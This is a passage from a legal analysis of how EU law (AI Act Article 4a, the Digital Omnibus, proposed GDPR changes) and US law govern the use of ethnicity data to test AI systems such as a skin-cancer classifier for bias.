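Article 10(5) covered only the developers of high-risk systems, whom the law calls providers. Article 4a also covers organizations that use those systems, called deployers, and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For these additional providers and deployers, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, which could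 exclude some groups from a service without being classed as high-risk. The wider permission creates no duty to test for bias, so a company can still choose not to find out whether its model is biased.

The main dispute was over how necessary the data had to be. The European Commission proposed opening the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems, according to the proposal's text on the Austrian Parliament's website. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping the requirement of strict necessity and clearly limiting the scope. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, restored the strict necessity standard, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The standard remained in the final law, which Parliament approved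 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a is in a chapter of the AI Act that has applied since February 2025, so developers could rely on it immediately. A sentence in the preamble could be read as delaying Article 4a until 2 August 2026, but that date has also passed. The old exception was in a part of the Act that was not due to apply until 2 August, so it was removed before anyone could use it.

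The duty to check high-risk systems for bias has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers can therefore use ethnicity data to look for bias well before they have to. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus mainly delayed deadlines and left the AI Act's excessive demands in place. That criticism fits the delays better than it fits Article 4a, which gives many organizations a new permission.

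### The ban on sorting people by race

Article 5 of the AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to categorize individuals in order to infer certain traits, including race, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission's guidelines give the example of labelling patients' images by skin colour for cancer diagnosis.

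The Act's definitions determine which of the attacks in earlier sections the ban could cover. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, a categorization system must have the purpose of assigning people to categories. The lesion classifier doesn't have that purpose, even if its features encode ethnicity. Someone who built a second classifier to infer ethnicity from those features could fall under the ban, at least if the inputs were portraits. Property inference would not, because it categorizes a dataset rather than a person.

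The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, which covers most of the published attacks. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The ban has a further exception for categorizing biometric data in law enforcement. These exceptions weaken the protection for a persecuted minority, because the authorities that the minority has most reason to fear may be exempt. Other laws, including the GDPR, may still limit what the police can do.

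### The clinic under EU law

The clinic may record ethnicity if patients explicitly consent, or if it needs the information for their care. It shouldn't refuse treatment to people who decline to answer, because consent under the GDPR has to be freely given.

The clinic may also test for bias. Software that helps diagnose cancer is normally a medical device that needs outside certification, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The clinic can rely on Article 4a whether it develops the classifier or only uses it. Explicit consent may be a simpler basis for a small volunteer test set, and patients could also agree to let an outside auditor see their answers. However, volunteers may differ from other patients, which could bias the test.

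Sharing updates is harder to assess. If the server or another clinic could reasonably use an update to learn about a particular patient, the update is health data and the clinics need a legal ground for sending it. Training with a fairness penalty also makes each update depend on the ethnicity labels. If another participant could recover a label from an update, the clinic that sent it might breach the condition that no other party accesses the data. Secure aggregation would reduce this risk.

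The clinic may generally publish that 95% of its patients belong to the community, but it shouldn't publish counts so small that they reveal individual patients' diagnoses. From August 2028 the AI Act will require the developer of such a classifier to give users relevant information about its training data where appropriate. A hospital with different patients needs the group shares to judge whether the classifier will work there, so this information could well include them, and the competitor could then read the figure instead of inferring it.

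### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR itself, which are not yet law. The presidency of the Council of the EU stressed that discussions of these changes were separate from those on the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The institutions can begin negotiating only after Parliament has agreed a position, so the text may still change considerably.

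The Council's version would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI based on a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a narrower rule for sensitive data, which could be in a training set only as an incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

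This wouldn't help the clinic, which collects health data deliberately. It matters more to a company that gathers millions of photographs from the web and can't check each one. But the company might still struggle to comply if it published a model whose features revealed people's ethnicity.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged. But it would add an article that treats data stripped of names as non-personal for a recipient who can't identify the people. For example, a university that received coded mole photographs might not have to apply the GDPR to them, while the clinic that held the key still would.

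The privacy group noyb objects that the general permission would let the profits of AI companies override people's rights. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the text would presume that a company's interest prevails, and that the safeguards it mentions would apply even without the new article. Cornelißen reads the text as still requiring the company's interests to be weighed case by case against those of the people concerned. The practical effect depends largely on which reading the courts adopt. Latvia objected, in comments collected by the Council of the EU, that an exception for AI alone would undermine the principle that the GDPR applies equally to all technologies.

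Supporters of looser rules think privacy authorities interpret the law too broadly. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes an enforcement culture that resists limits on what counts as personal data, and recommends adopting both the legitimate-interest rule and the exception for incidental sensitive data. One argument for the exception is that developers can't remove every trace of ethnicity from a large collection of photographs of people.

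The argument for using sensitive data is stronger for bias testing than for general training. A test needs labels for a limited number of people, and the developer can delete the labels afterwards, whereas training can leave traces of every photograph in a model that the developer then distributes.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9, so the rules depend on the industry and the state. Lending has the clearest restriction. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race. One exception lets a lender ask in order to test its own compliance with the law.

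By contrast, federal law requires mortgage lenders to ask about race and ethnicity so that regulators can detect discrimination. If someone applies in person and declines to answer, the lender must infer this information from the person's appearance or surname and record it. For most other loans, lenders who want to measure bias often rely on estimates of applicants' race and ethnicity.

Some states regulate biometric data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The law's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, demographic data and information captured from a patient in a health care setting. The clinic's mole photographs would therefore be exempt, but a company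 that scanned customers' faces to estimate their race could be liable for the scan itself. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce.

A US clinic could record ethnicity and use it to check the quality of its care without the special exception a European clinic needs. The federal health privacy rule, HIPAA, also makes some data easier to share. One way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 listed identifiers, which include full-face photographs but not race. A close-up of a mole labelled with the patient's race could qualify as de-identified if the other identifiers were gone and the clinic didn't know how to identify the patient from what remained. Qualifying doesn't depend on whether a model trained on the picture would reveal the patient's membership.

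But the legal pressure to test for bias has weakened. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its civil rights rules for organizations it funds.

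An executive order can't repeal a statute. Employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act, and the Supreme Court recognized such claims in housing in 2015. Patients have fewer options. Title VI of the Act bans racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including most hospitals, but a 2001 Supreme Court decision prevents private individuals from using it to sue over unintended effects. If a classifier missed twice as many cancers in one ethnic group, and nobody had intended this, a Title VI claim would depend on a federal agency choosing to act.
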